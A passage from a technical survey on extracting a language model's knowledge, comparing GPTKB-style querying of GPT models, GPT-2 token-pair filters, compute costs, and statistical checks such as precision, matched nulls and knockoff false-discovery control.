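where $f(r)$ is the number of times $r$ occurs, $f_{\max}$ is the count for the most frequent predicate, and "clip" keeps the result between 0.75 and 0.95. If the most frequent predicate occurs 3 million times, one that occurs 10,000 times needs a similarity of about 0.86, while one that occurs 100 times needs only 0.75. Rare predicates therefore merge more easily. This step left 567,000 predicates, and the same procedure reduced 103,000 types of entity to 4,715.

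Hu and colleagues merged duplicate entities only for people. To be merged, two entries had to share a birth date, have labels with a similarity above 0.85, and agree exactly on 30% of their triples. These rules are meant to catch pairs such as "John F. Kennedy" and "John Fitzgerald Kennedy". They did not cover rivers, and GPTKB has five entries for the Elbe. Three give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

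### The size and accuracy of the first version

The finished knowledge base has 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities, an average of 35 each. About 860,000 entities have ten triples, 66,000 have fifty, and most of the others are close to one of these numbers. This clustering around round numbers suggests that the number of triples per entity depends more on the prompt's guidance about length than on how much GPT-4o-mini knows.

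To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples and searched the web for the subject and object of each. Llama 3.1 70B then judged each triple from the top five search snippets, rating 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. Because most triples were rated only plausible, the real accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to over 90%. The search also left out the predicate, so a snippet could include both names without their relationship. In a separate sample of 1,000 entities, Llama confirmed that 74% existed, rated 9% as plausible and could not verify 17%.

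The model itself accounts for part of the low score. On about 20,000 entities, the web search confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o, OpenAI's larger model.

Wikidata is far larger than GPTKB, with 113 million entities, but it lacks many of GPTKB's subjects. In a sample of 2,000 subjects, 24% had a Wikidata entry under exactly the same name, 6.5% had one under a similar name, and 69.5% had no match. A second estimate, weighted by layer, put the missing share at 63%. Some of the missing subjects are made up or are alternative names, so both figures overstate how much is new. Wikidata also lacked more than 10 of GPTKB's 41 triples about Vannevar Bush. One of these credits him with the concept of hypertext, and another gives his number of children, but is off by one. GPTKB also has 342,000 triples about historical significance and 84,000 about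 art style, and Wikidata has no property for either.

### Versions 1.5 and 2.0

For *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), Hu, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the crawl with GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The crawl yielded about the same number of triples, spread over 6.1 million entities. The automated judge rated 75.5% of a sample of 1,000 triples as true and 19.5% as false, compared with 7% false for the first version. However, the judge now chose between three labels instead of four and rated only 5% as plausible, so the increase doesn't show that GPT-4.1 made more mistakes. A manual check of 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false.

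The audit found that accuracy stayed roughly constant from the first layers to the last, even as the share of entities found in Wikidata fell. It contrasts the 75% with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a standard test. The two figures are hard to compare because MMLU is multiple-choice and also tests reasoning. Of 50 triples in the knowledge base that could not be verified by hand, 32 had the wrong object, usually something closely related to the right one. For example, one lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district.

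Both versions used an entity's name as its identifier. If the crawl had already queried the model about the city of Munich, it would skip the 2005 film *Munich*, and the two would end up in one entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a new version that gives each entity a number and a short description. When a name turns up, the program retrieves the five most similar names already in the knowledge base and gives GPT-5-mini their descriptions, along with the triple that contains the new name. From (Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich), GPT-5-mini can rule out the city. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the film, which the program includes in later prompts so that the answers are about the film. The program checks names shared by many entities a second time, using their descriptions. "Faculty of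 Law", for example, has more than 300 entries, one for each university.

In the finished knowledge base, 131,990 entities share their name with at least one other. In manual checks, 98 of 100 merges between identical names were correct, as were 91 of 100 between different names.

| | GPTKB | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that supplied the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
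| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples rated true by the automated judge | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Triples rated plausible by the automated judge | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Entities not in Wikidata | 63% | 57% | 36.8% |

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that human graders rated 94.5% of 200 triples from the new version as true. The share rated true by the automated judge fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when it was not given the subject's description. Some of the apparent errors in earlier versions may therefore have come from a judge that lacked the information to identify which Munich a triple was about. The model, the crawl and the grading all changed between versions, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

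*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used a similar crawl to make models write encyclopedia articles, taking new subjects from the links in each article. The articles were split into separate claims and checked against Wikipedia. For GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Accuracy figures for these collections therefore depend heavily on how graders treat claims for which they find no evidence. *LLMpedia* also compared the first 120,000 subjects from three models and found an overlap of only 7.3%. These crawls were far from complete, so the low overlap may reflect the order in which the models reached subjects rather than differences in what they know.

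### What questions offer

The main argument for asking the model itself is that it works on models whose owners publish neither the weights nor the training data. Erasure scores and SAE features require a model's internal activations, and the GPT-2 filter requires its weights. Nobody outside OpenAI has either for GPT-4.1, but Hu and colleagues extracted 100 million facts from it through the paid interface that any customer can use.

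The results are also more informative than a list of names. The GPT-2 filter returned only the name " Tom Brady", whereas a triple would give his sport or team. Names can be any length. Anyone can search the collection as a database, for instance to count films or find everyone with a given occupation. Since each answer leads to new subjects, the crawl also avoids the availability bias of benchmarks.

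GPTKB's procedure needs a model that can follow instructions, which rules out GPT-2. It also looks only for named entities, so " steering wheel" and " stock market", which the GPT-2 filter found, would not become subjects.

Hu and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound because it depends on the wording of their prompts, and better prompts may exist. The number of correct facts is a lower bound, but the total of 101 million triples is not, because it includes errors and repetitions. Hu and colleagues count only about 33 million triples as correct when calculating the cost per fact. According to the audit, at least 2% of the entities in version 1.5 are other names for entities already there. Even the correct triples may include lucky guesses, such as the native languages that GPT-3 seems to have inferred from people's names.

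### Sampling a pair and filtering by probability

GPT-2's word pairs allow a simpler way to use the model's output. A comment on *Localising recognition* suggests picking a random first token, letting the model predict the second, and perhaps filtering the pairs by probability. This requires no knowledge of heads or neurons. One forward pass gives a probability for every possible second token, so running each of the 50,257 tokens once would cover all 2.5 billion pairs without random sampling.

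The invented probabilities below show what such a filter would find and what it would miss. The last column is the second token's probability after the first token, divided by its overall probability.

| Pair | Probability after the first token | Probability in general | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| " Hong Kong" | 0.90 | 0.00005 | 18,000 |
| " San Francisco" | 0.45 | 0.0001 | 4,500 |
| " San Diego" | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 4,000 |
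| " San Antonio" | 0.05 | 0.00002 | 2,500 |
| " hot dog" | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 |
| " according to" | 0.95 | 0.025 | 38 |
| " of the" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7 |

With a probability cut-off of 0.3, the filter finds " Hong Kong" and " San Francisco" but misses the other three names. It also accepts " according to" and " of the". Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 would recover the missing names but also accept many ordinary combinations such as " of a" and " of his".

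The filter misses names because the probability is split among all the tokens that could follow " San" or " hot". It accepts grammatical pairs because GPT-2 has to predict something after every token, including those that never begin a name. Recognition happens once both tokens are present, so " San Diego" and " San Antonio" do not compete for probability.

The comment does not rule out other measures based on the model's predictions, and the ratio in the last column is an obvious one. A cut-off of 100 would keep all five names and reject the two grammatical pairs. GPT-2's own average predictions could provide the general probability of each token, so this version would not need a corpus either.

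The ratio would introduce other errors. If a token normally has a probability of one in 100 million, a pair passes once that rises to one in a million, which could easily happen by chance. General patterns can also raise the ratio. Surnames are more likely after " Governor" than elsewhere, so " Governor Peterson" might pass even if no governor of that name appeared in GPT-2's training data. GPT-2 would only be predicting the kind of word that comes next, much as GPT-3 can predict a native language from a name.

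The method works on closed models only if the owner makes token probabilities available. Veseli and colleagues could apply their probability filter to GPT-3 but not to ChatGPT or GPT-4, because OpenAI's interface gave direct access to these probabilities only for GPT-3.

*Localising recognition* does not compare its filter with this baseline, so it is unclear which would give the cleaner list for GPT-2. The two might work better together. GPT-2 is unlikely to predict " Kong" after " Marshall" or " flowers" after " electrical", so a probability check could remove some of the false pairs that the circuit accepts.

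## What each method costs

GPT-2 small is small enough to search by brute force. A researcher could train a probe to detect familiar pairs, run all 2.5 billion pairs through the model and keep the ones the probe flags. The weight-based filter skips most of this computation. Searching a corpus also reduces it, because a corpus contains only the pairs that people write.

### Operation counts for GPT-2 small

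The counts below are rough arithmetic from GPT-2 small's dimensions, not published measurements. An operation is one multiplication or one addition.

Each of the model's 12 layers has four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two MLP matrices of 768 × 3,072 weights, about 7.1 million weights in all. Processing a token uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so each layer takes about 14 million operations per token, and all 12 take about 170 million. This total leaves out the unembedding, which a recognition probe does not need, and the comparisons between positions, which are negligible for two tokens and add about a tenth for passages of 1,024 tokens.

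GPT-2 only looks backwards, so its work on the first token of a pair is the same whatever comes second. A program can do that work once for each of the 50,257 tokens and store the results. Each pair then costs only the second token's pass. With $V = 50{,}257$, the three ways of covering every pair cost

$$\text{one head's affinity matrix:}\quad 2 \times 64 \times V^2 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{11},$$

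$$\text{first layer:}\quad 1.4 \times 10^{7} \times V^2 \approx 3.6 \times 10^{16}, \qquad \text{whole model:}\quad 1.7 \times 10^{8} \times V^2 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{17}.$$

The table adds a corpus of one billion tokens and the method that lists pairs by next-token probability. The times assume a graphics card that sustains 5 trillion operations per second, a round figure chosen for illustration.

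| Computation | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Affinity matrix of one head | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.06 seconds |
| Next-token probabilities after every single token | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 2.5 seconds |
| Every pair through the first layer | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 hours |
| One billion tokens of text through the whole model | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9 hours |
| Every pair through the whole model | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 24 hours |

Computing the affinity matrix takes about 110,000 times fewer operations than running every pair through the first layer. Computing the queries and keys adds about 3% to that, and the second step only adds two stored numbers for each remaining pair. These counts are consistent with the claim in *Localising recognition* that the filter runs in under a second on a T4, an older Nvidia graphics card.

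For a model this small, though, running every token pair through it would take only about a day. The time saved would matter more for Llama-3-8b, which has about 16 billion token pairs and roughly 7 billion weights in its layers. Running every pair through that model would take about 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or nearly a year and a half at the same speed.

Speed is also a weak reason to prefer the filter to next-token probabilities. The probability method needs 38 times as many operations as the affinity matrix, but it still finishes in seconds and doesn't require finding a circuit first. Its weakness is that its list misses names such as " San Antonio".

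Based on these counts, combining the methods would also take little compute. The first step of the earlier filter left about a million pairs, and running them through the whole model would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a minute. A researcher could use a probe for recognition in a later layer to check whether the rest of GPT-2 also treats " Marshall Kong" as familiar.

### Larger vocabularies and longer phrases

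The filter is much faster than brute force, but its running time grows at the same rate. Doubling the vocabulary quadruples the number of pairs, and both methods have to cover them all. *Localising recognition* acknowledges this and explains that the filter multiplies out the full affinity matrix to find the large entries. The circuit reduces only the work per pair.

According to the post, it may be possible to avoid computing the full matrix. One candidate is approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds large dot products without calculating all of them. The filter does not use this method, which would miss some pairs.

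The computation needed to search text grows with the length of the corpus but not with the size of the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary tends to reduce it, because the same text splits into fewer tokens. For a given model, running every pair of tokens takes as much computation as reading one token of text per pair, so running all of GPT-2's pairs takes as much as searching a corpus of 2.5 billion tokens. Doubling a corpus doubles the computation, but the second half usually adds fewer new phrases than the first because common phrases recur.

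Searching text has a much larger advantage for longer phrases. One pass over a corpus produces the internal states for phrases of every length. The program can score all 131,328 spans in a 512-token article without a separate pass for each, because it computes each span's erasure score by adding up probability drops it has already calculated at each position.

A brute-force search has to start again for each sequence length. Even if a program reuses the work on the first two tokens, running all 1.3 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences through the first layer would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 11 years on the card assumed above. Running them through the whole model would take about 140 years.

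A circuit might avoid this growth because attention compares two positions at a time. The filter's author made this argument when discussing the earlier version. The $V^2$ term comes from comparing a query with a key, so searching a circuit that handles three-token phrases would not necessarily take $V^3$ comparisons.

For example, suppose a circuit recognises " Martin Luther King" by matching " Luther" with " Martin" and " King" with " Luther". A program could list the pairs that pass each match and join those that share a middle token. If a million pairs pass, spread evenly over the vocabulary, each token begins about 20 of them. Joining them gives about 20 million three-token candidates instead of 127 trillion, and running these through the whole model would take about 11 minutes.

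Nobody has shown that GPT-2 has a circuit like this, and both versions of the filter return only pairs. The list printed earlier contains " Martin Luther", " Luther King" and " Luther Strange" (a former US senator), so joining its pairs would produce " Martin Luther King" but also the false name " Martin Luther Strange", which something else would have to reject.

The model may also combine the tokens in stages. If a later layer compares " King" with a state that already represents " Martin Luther", its affinity table needs a row or column for every possible pair of tokens, which brings the number of entries back to $V^3$. Busigin and Pinter's results for Llama-2-7b are consistent with combining in stages, since three-token words needed more layers than two-token words. A search could still stay small if only a few million merged states mattered, but it would need a reliable way to find them.

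### Training probes and autoencoders

The operation counts apply only once a researcher has a signal to look for. In the erasure study, getting this signal took far longer than reading the text. Feucht and colleagues report that each probe took 6 to 8 hours to train on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. They trained five probes, one per offset, for each of the 32 layers, the embeddings and the final output, or 170 probes per model. At the reported rate, that takes about 1,000 to 1,400 hours of computing.

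Most of this work went into studying the effect. Producing the list requires only six probes, because the erasure score uses only layers 1 and 9 at offsets 0, −1 and −2. Training these six would take 36 to 48 hours and cost under $50 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, compared with up to about $1,400 for the full set. The list came from only 500 documents, which contained about 256,000 tokens in the Wikipedia version.

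Reported training times for SAEs vary widely. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives about 13 minutes on an H100, a fast data-centre card, for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 7.9 hours on an A800 for about 100 million tokens, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on an A100 for a language-model SAE. The models, cards and SAE designs differ, so these times give only a range for small research projects.

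A researcher who does not know which layer holds the familiarity signal may need an SAE for each layer, in which case the computation required would grow with the model's depth. *ScopeSAE* tries to avoid this by choosing among layers during a single run.

Complete sets of SAEs require far more resources. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B (Google DeepMind, 2024). The project also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 22 million gigabytes. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

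Google DeepMind paid these costs and released the SAEs free of charge, so other researchers can use them without training their own.

### Researcher time

Most of the work in using the filter is finding the circuit. *Localising recognition* gives the filter's running time but not how long it took to identify head 7 and neuron 0.2946, work out how they interact and choose the thresholds. An hour of that work would be at least 3,600 times the filter's running time.

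Other projects give some idea of how long such work can take. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation on those prompts. The *Fact Finding* team spent six to seven months on athletes' sports without finding a way to list the facts. A weight-based search can therefore take months and produce no list, a risk that operation counts do not measure.

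Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might help people interpret circuits in longer texts. If it does, weight-based methods could compare more favorably with searching text, because searching a known circuit already takes few resources.

### The price of questions

Questioning a model through a paid API requires no probes or circuits, and most of the cost is the provider's fees. Hu and colleagues paid $3,500 for the first GPTKB, including trial runs, and the main crawl took 27 hours. They could send up to 100 batches of 10,000 names at once, so the time depended heavily on how many requests OpenAI would process in parallel. The price includes the requests that produced no facts, about half of the total.

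Hu and colleagues report that version 1.5 cost $14,136 in fees and took 18 days. It contained almost the same number of triples as the first version, so asking a stronger model cost about four times as much per triple. The difference is smaller for triples that the automated judge rated true (31% of the first version and 75.5% of version 1.5), which cost about $112 per million in the first version and $187 in version 1.5. This comparison is rough, because the two versions were graded on different scales and the first version's cost includes trial runs.

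The cost of a crawl grows with the number of names it reaches, which is hard to predict. Limiting the crawl to a narrow subject keeps the cost low. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, the OpenAI calls for dozens of crawls about ancient Babylon, a television series and a German stock index cost about $80 in total. A typical Babylon crawl with GPT-4.1-mini took about three hours and found around 1,700 named entities.

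Some crawls on the same subject never finished. The researchers stopped runs with Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 after 96 hours, when the runs had collected an average of 440,000 and 190,000 entities, respectively. Three GPT-4.1-mini crawls, in Italian, German and French, also ran for 96 hours, mostly because the model kept generating slight variations on names it had already given. Anyone paying per request would need to set a spending limit.

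### What a new model makes necessary again

The same corpus, prompts and filter code can be used for more than one model. Most of the other work must be repeated whenever the model changes.

| Method | Reusable across models | Needed again for each model | Needed for another list from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | The corpus, reference lists and code | Probes or SAEs, and a pass over the corpus | A pass over any new text |
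| GPT-2 filter | The general idea and some of the mathematics | The search for heads and neurons, and the thresholds | Under a second of computing |
| Direct questioning | The prompts and the code for merging duplicates | The whole crawl | A new crawl for each new subject or prompt |

Probes do not transfer between models because each one reads a particular model's internal states and predicts tokens from that model's vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues trained separate sets for Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. SAEs have the same limitation. For Gemma 3, the next family of models, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion parameters.

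Circuits found in one model may partly transfer to another. Neuron 2946 has no fixed counterpart in other models, and Kamoda and colleagues' six-term split of the attention score needs changes for models with rotary position embeddings. However, Busigin and Pinter found the same division of work between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested. If recognition circuits are equally consistent, a researcher could start in the early layers of a second model and look for the same pattern, which would make the second search shorter than the first. Nobody has yet published a filter for a second model, so it is unknown how much shorter the search would be.

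## How many listed items are false

The GPT-2 filter examines all 2.5 billion token pairs and could wrongly accept any false one. A search of text examines far fewer pairs, so even with the same detector, it should list fewer false items.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose GPT-2 has learned 100,000 pairs, and a detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the other pairs. One researcher runs the detector on every pair in the vocabulary, while another runs it only on the 10 million distinct pairs that occur in a corpus, which happen to include all the learned ones.

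| | Every pair in the vocabulary | Pairs that occur in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs examined | 2.5 billion | 10 million |
| Known pairs found | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| False items | about 250,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 24% | 99% |

If $N$ is the number of pairs examined, $K$ the number of known pairs among them, $h$ the share of known pairs that the detector finds and $f$ the share of other pairs that it accepts, then

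$$\text{precision} = \frac{hK}{hK + f(N-K)} .$$

Only $N$ differs between the two searches. Searching the corpus raises the *prior*, the probability that a pair is known before the detector examines it, from 1 in 25,000 for the vocabulary to 1 in 100. A positive result multiplies the odds by $h/f$, or 8,000, in both cases. A pair from the corpus is then almost certain to be known, but a pair from the vocabulary is still more likely to be false than known. To reach 99% precision on the whole vocabulary, the detector could wrongly accept only about one pair in 3 million.

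The example makes two assumptions that favour searching text. Real corpora leave out some known pairs, and the detector may make more mistakes on pairs that people write, such as " his car", than on random ones. If it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the corpus pairs, precision would fall to 89%. It would have to wrongly accept one in 40 to do as badly as the search of the whole vocabulary. But the detector could instead make more mistakes on random pairs, because training does little to correct a model's response to pairs that never occur.

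### Why a high AUROC is not enough

An AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how rare the known pairs are and it covers the whole ranking, while a list uses only the top. For pairs ending in "iens", Kamoda and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for head 7. On average, a token that precedes "iens" in web text therefore scores higher than 90% of the tokens that do not, but lower than the other 10%, which is about 5,000 tokens.

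The next table continues the invented example with three detectors. The scores of known and unknown pairs are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width, and each detector's threshold is set to find 80% of the known pairs.

| AUROC | Unknown pairs accepted | Precision, whole vocabulary | Precision, corpus pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1 in 5 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 140 | 0.4% | 53% |
| 0.9994 | 1 in 10,000 | 24% | 99% |

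A stricter threshold gives a shorter list, which can have a much smaller share of false pairs. If the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 had to find only 10% of the known pairs, it would return 10,000 of them and about 6,000 false ones from the whole vocabulary, for a precision of 62%. But this figure depends on the far tail of the bell curve, and real scores may not follow that curve there.

Small tests cannot measure such low error rates. Brzezinka's familiarity signal separated famous athletes from obscure ones almost perfectly, but he tested only 42 of each. A detector that made no mistakes on 42 unfamiliar names could still have a true error rate of up to about 7%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 unfamiliar items with no mistakes. Those items should also come from the material that the search will cover, so the GPT-2 filter should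 be tested on random pairs from the vocabulary rather than obscure names from Wikipedia.

### False about the world or false about the model

A pair counts as right in the 24% figure only if it is one of the 100,000 known pairs. Someone who reads weights could reply that many of the other pairs are real responses of the model, like the glitches that *Localising recognition* predicts. If neuron 0.2946 does activate on " Samsung Davis", the filter has described the neuron correctly, even though no such name exists.

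Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured such accidents in a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied its matrices together to get tables of direct connections, including one from each current token to each possible next token. In that table, the largest entry in the row for "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. They attribute such entries to the residual stream having only 256 dimensions.

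They then measured each connection's *effectiveness*, which is how far it changes the model's output probabilities, and its *helpfulness*, which is how much the model's prediction error rises when they remove it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the best ones from "IN", because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions", and the little effect it had was harmful. So the pair correctly describes one table of weights, but it is wrong about the text and almost useless for predicting what the model will output.

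An entry's size does not reveal whether it is an accident. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections led to the first bytes of Chinese characters and did help the model. But overall, Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of connections with almost no loss of accuracy, while removing the smallest 70% did much more damage. The table came from the weights alone, but they estimated effectiveness by running the model over about 537 million tokens of its training text.

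The two standards therefore need separate precision scores. In the invented example, suppose a check with full forward passes shows that the neuron responds to all 80,000 known pairs and to 200,000 of the 250,000 others. Precision is still 24% if only known pairs count as correct, but 85% if every pair that activates the neuron counts. The remaining 50,000 fail both standards, because they are not known pairs and the filter's approximations wrongly predicted that the neuron would respond to them.

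If "the model recognises this pair" means only that one neuron is active, then no pair that activates the neuron can count as a mistake, and the 85% figure doesn't show whether the neuron is a good sign of familiarity. The claim that the model recognises a pair needs evidence from elsewhere in the model, such as a recognition signal in a later layer or a difference in how the model continues the text.

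### A comparison as wide as the search

Chance can also mislead a researcher earlier, during a search through many neurons or features for one that seems meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without allowing for how many would pass by chance. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which some measurements of the activations appear to track whether a film review is positive.

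A *matched null* estimates how many items would pass by luck, by running the same search on random or scrambled material and counting the passes. The random search has to test as many candidates as the real one, so a search of 400,000 directions needs 400,000 random directions for comparison. Suppose one random direction in 10,000 would pass a test by luck. A comparison with 500 random directions would find none 95% of the time, while the real search would turn up about 40 by luck.

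*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this mistake. The project looked for neurons that store programming idioms by projecting each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary. All 13 idioms passed a test fixed in advance, in which 500 random directions scored zero. But the search for neurons had covered about 396,000 directions. When the random search was equally wide, neurons matched the idioms at only 0.7 to 1.8 times the random rate, and for 11 of the 13 idioms a random direction ranked an idiom's token first. Mining a corpus for the idioms worked better for all 13. The work is an unreviewed pilot study, and LessWrong automatically rejected a copy under a rule against text written with language models. Its figures need confirmation, but the objection to comparing against only 500 random directions does not depend on them.

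*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) gives the mathematics for a simple case. If each random direction receives a score from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the best of $N$ scores is on average about

$$s\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

when $N$ is large. The formula gives $3.5s$ for 500 draws and $5.1s$ for 396,000. A direction that scores $4.5s$ would easily beat the best of 500 random ones, but it would be unremarkable among 396,000. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, so working in a very large space does not protect a search from lucky matches.

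According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 random runs are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value after $B$ runs is $1/(B+1)$. Each run must be as large as the search being tested, so a search of 400,000 directions requires 20 runs of 400,000 draws each, rather than 20 single draws.

Random directions used as a baseline also have to go through the same readout as the real ones. *Commutator Memory* (2026) compares the tokens that a direction in a model's weights affects most with those that random directions affect most. The top 20 tokens overlapped by 35–49%, depending on the model, whereas 20 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would show almost no overlap. Some tokens react to nearly any change, and a researcher who compared only against randomly drawn tokens would mistake these reactions for a finding.

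*Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* had a similar problem when it trained an SAE with 24,576 features and tried to match each feature with a class of entity, such as humans. In the first test, 41 features passed, but so did 23 random directions. A test that lets 5% through by chance would pass about 1,200 of 24,576 candidates, and a second condition removed most but not all of these. One class was also easy to match because it made up 63% of the test data. The corrected test required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions and to fit one class clearly better than the others. No features or random directions passed this test.

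That result doesn't show that the features were meaningless, because each one had only about eight usable activations. A strict comparison with so little data will reject true items along with false ones.

For facts, a comparable baseline may be to guess the same answer every time. The same project predicted people's native languages from the model's internal states and kept a prediction only if other links in a knowledge graph supported it. All 55 kept predictions were right. When the project instead guessed "French" for everyone, the same check kept 63 guesses, and 88.9% of them were right. The check was selecting people with French connections, so most of the original success required no knowledge from the model.

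Trying many explanations has the same effect as searching many directions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model propose 100 explanations for each weight and kept the one that scored best. The share of weights that counted as interpretable rose with the number of proposals, then levelled off. Changing the language model also changed this share by up to about 30 percentage points. The networks they compared kept the same ranking, because each got the same number of attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence that weight-sparse models are easier to interpret than other models than it is for any particular share of interpretable weights.

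Nobody has published a matched null for the GPT-2 filter. One simple version would shuffle the second tokens among the 260 printed pairs, giving entries like " Tom wheel" and " steering Brady", and ask people to grade both lists without knowing which is which. This would show how much the matching adds beyond choosing words that often occur in names. It would also show how generous the graders are, since a common first name combined with a common surname is usually somebody's name. A second version would run the same search of 2.5 billion pairs using a randomly chosen first-layer neuron and produce a list of the same length.

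### Controlling false discoveries among features

Genetics researchers have long had to pick a few relevant genes from thousands of candidates. One of their methods is to build an artificial copy of each candidate, called a *knockoff*, and keep the candidates that clearly outperform their copies. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies this method to SAE features.

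He used an SAE with 32,768 features for one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested the 512 features that were most active on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The question was which of them carry information about whether a review is positive. For each feature he generated a knockoff with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the reviews' labels. He then trained a classifier on all 1,024 variables. If $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on feature $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the knockoff, the feature's score is

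$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

A feature with no information about sentiment is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are luck. The method keeps every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

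$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\left(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\right)} \le q .$$

The symbol # means "the number of", and $q$ is the *false discovery rate* the researcher will accept, which is the expected share of false items among those selected. Enkhbayar set $q$ to 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features (25.2%) passed. The inequality holds only if at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

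The test does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can fail because there was too little data to detect its contribution, or because it represents something real but unrelated to sentiment, such as the names of actors. The 10% limit on false selections applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of the 129 may be false, although he writes that at most 10% are.

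The guarantee also requires knockoffs that imitate the features well. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-curve distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, but SAE features are zero much of the time. One of his highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2% of inputs. The experiment used one random seed and one task, and it measured association without testing whether the features affect the model's output.

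A similar test, using known and unknown names instead of positive and negative reviews, could help choose recognition features. It would limit the share of false features among those selected, but not the share of false names on a list made with them, because a feature that passes the test can still respond to 250,000 meaningless pairs.

### Typical errors of each method

Most false items from weight reading are pairs of tokens that people don't use together. Some look arbitrary, such as " Murray Hour". Others resemble real phrases, such as " Orlando Lightning", which combines a Florida city with the name of a hockey team from Tampa, also in Florida. If many errors are like this, the false pairs are not spread evenly over the vocabulary, and a hurried grader may accept them. For example, a grader could take " Montreal papers" to mean the city's newspapers. Checking each listed pair against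 a large corpus would remove many of the accidental ones, but the final list would then depend on text.

Text search returns pieces of phrases, though rarely words that never appear together. Every occurrence of "New York City" also contains "York City", so the fragment appears in a corpus at least as often as the full name. Longer spans also vastly outnumber pairs, and nearly all of them begin or end in the wrong place. The 10 million candidates in the invented example were only pairs, so its 99% does not apply to longer phrases. Wrong boundaries help explain why fewer than half of the sequences that Feucht and colleagues found for Llama-2-7b were words or names, although all came from real articles. Headings such as "External links" are a different kind of error, since a model may well treat them as units but few people would want them on a list of its knowledge.

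Direct questioning produces errors because a model tends to answer whatever it is asked. These errors have little to do with the size of a search, since the method does not go through billions of combinations. The false entries are usually well-formed statements with a wrong detail, or claims about people and things that do not exist, and they are harder to spot than "electrical flowers".

Asking a model the same question again is a weak check on whether its answer is true. *Verified Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* describes an experiment in which two runs of the same family of models gave the same wrong answer about all seven invented entities they were asked to confirm. Such agreement is evidence of what the model believes, but not that the belief is true. An answer that changes with the wording of the question is poor evidence of what the model believes, even if the answer is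 true.

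## What each method misses

If " San Antonio" is missing from a list of GPT-2's known pairs, a reader might conclude that GPT-2 does not know it. The strength of that conclusion depends on the method's recall. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model knows an item, judged before looking at the list, and let $h$ be the method's recall for items of that kind. If the method rarely lists unknown items, then

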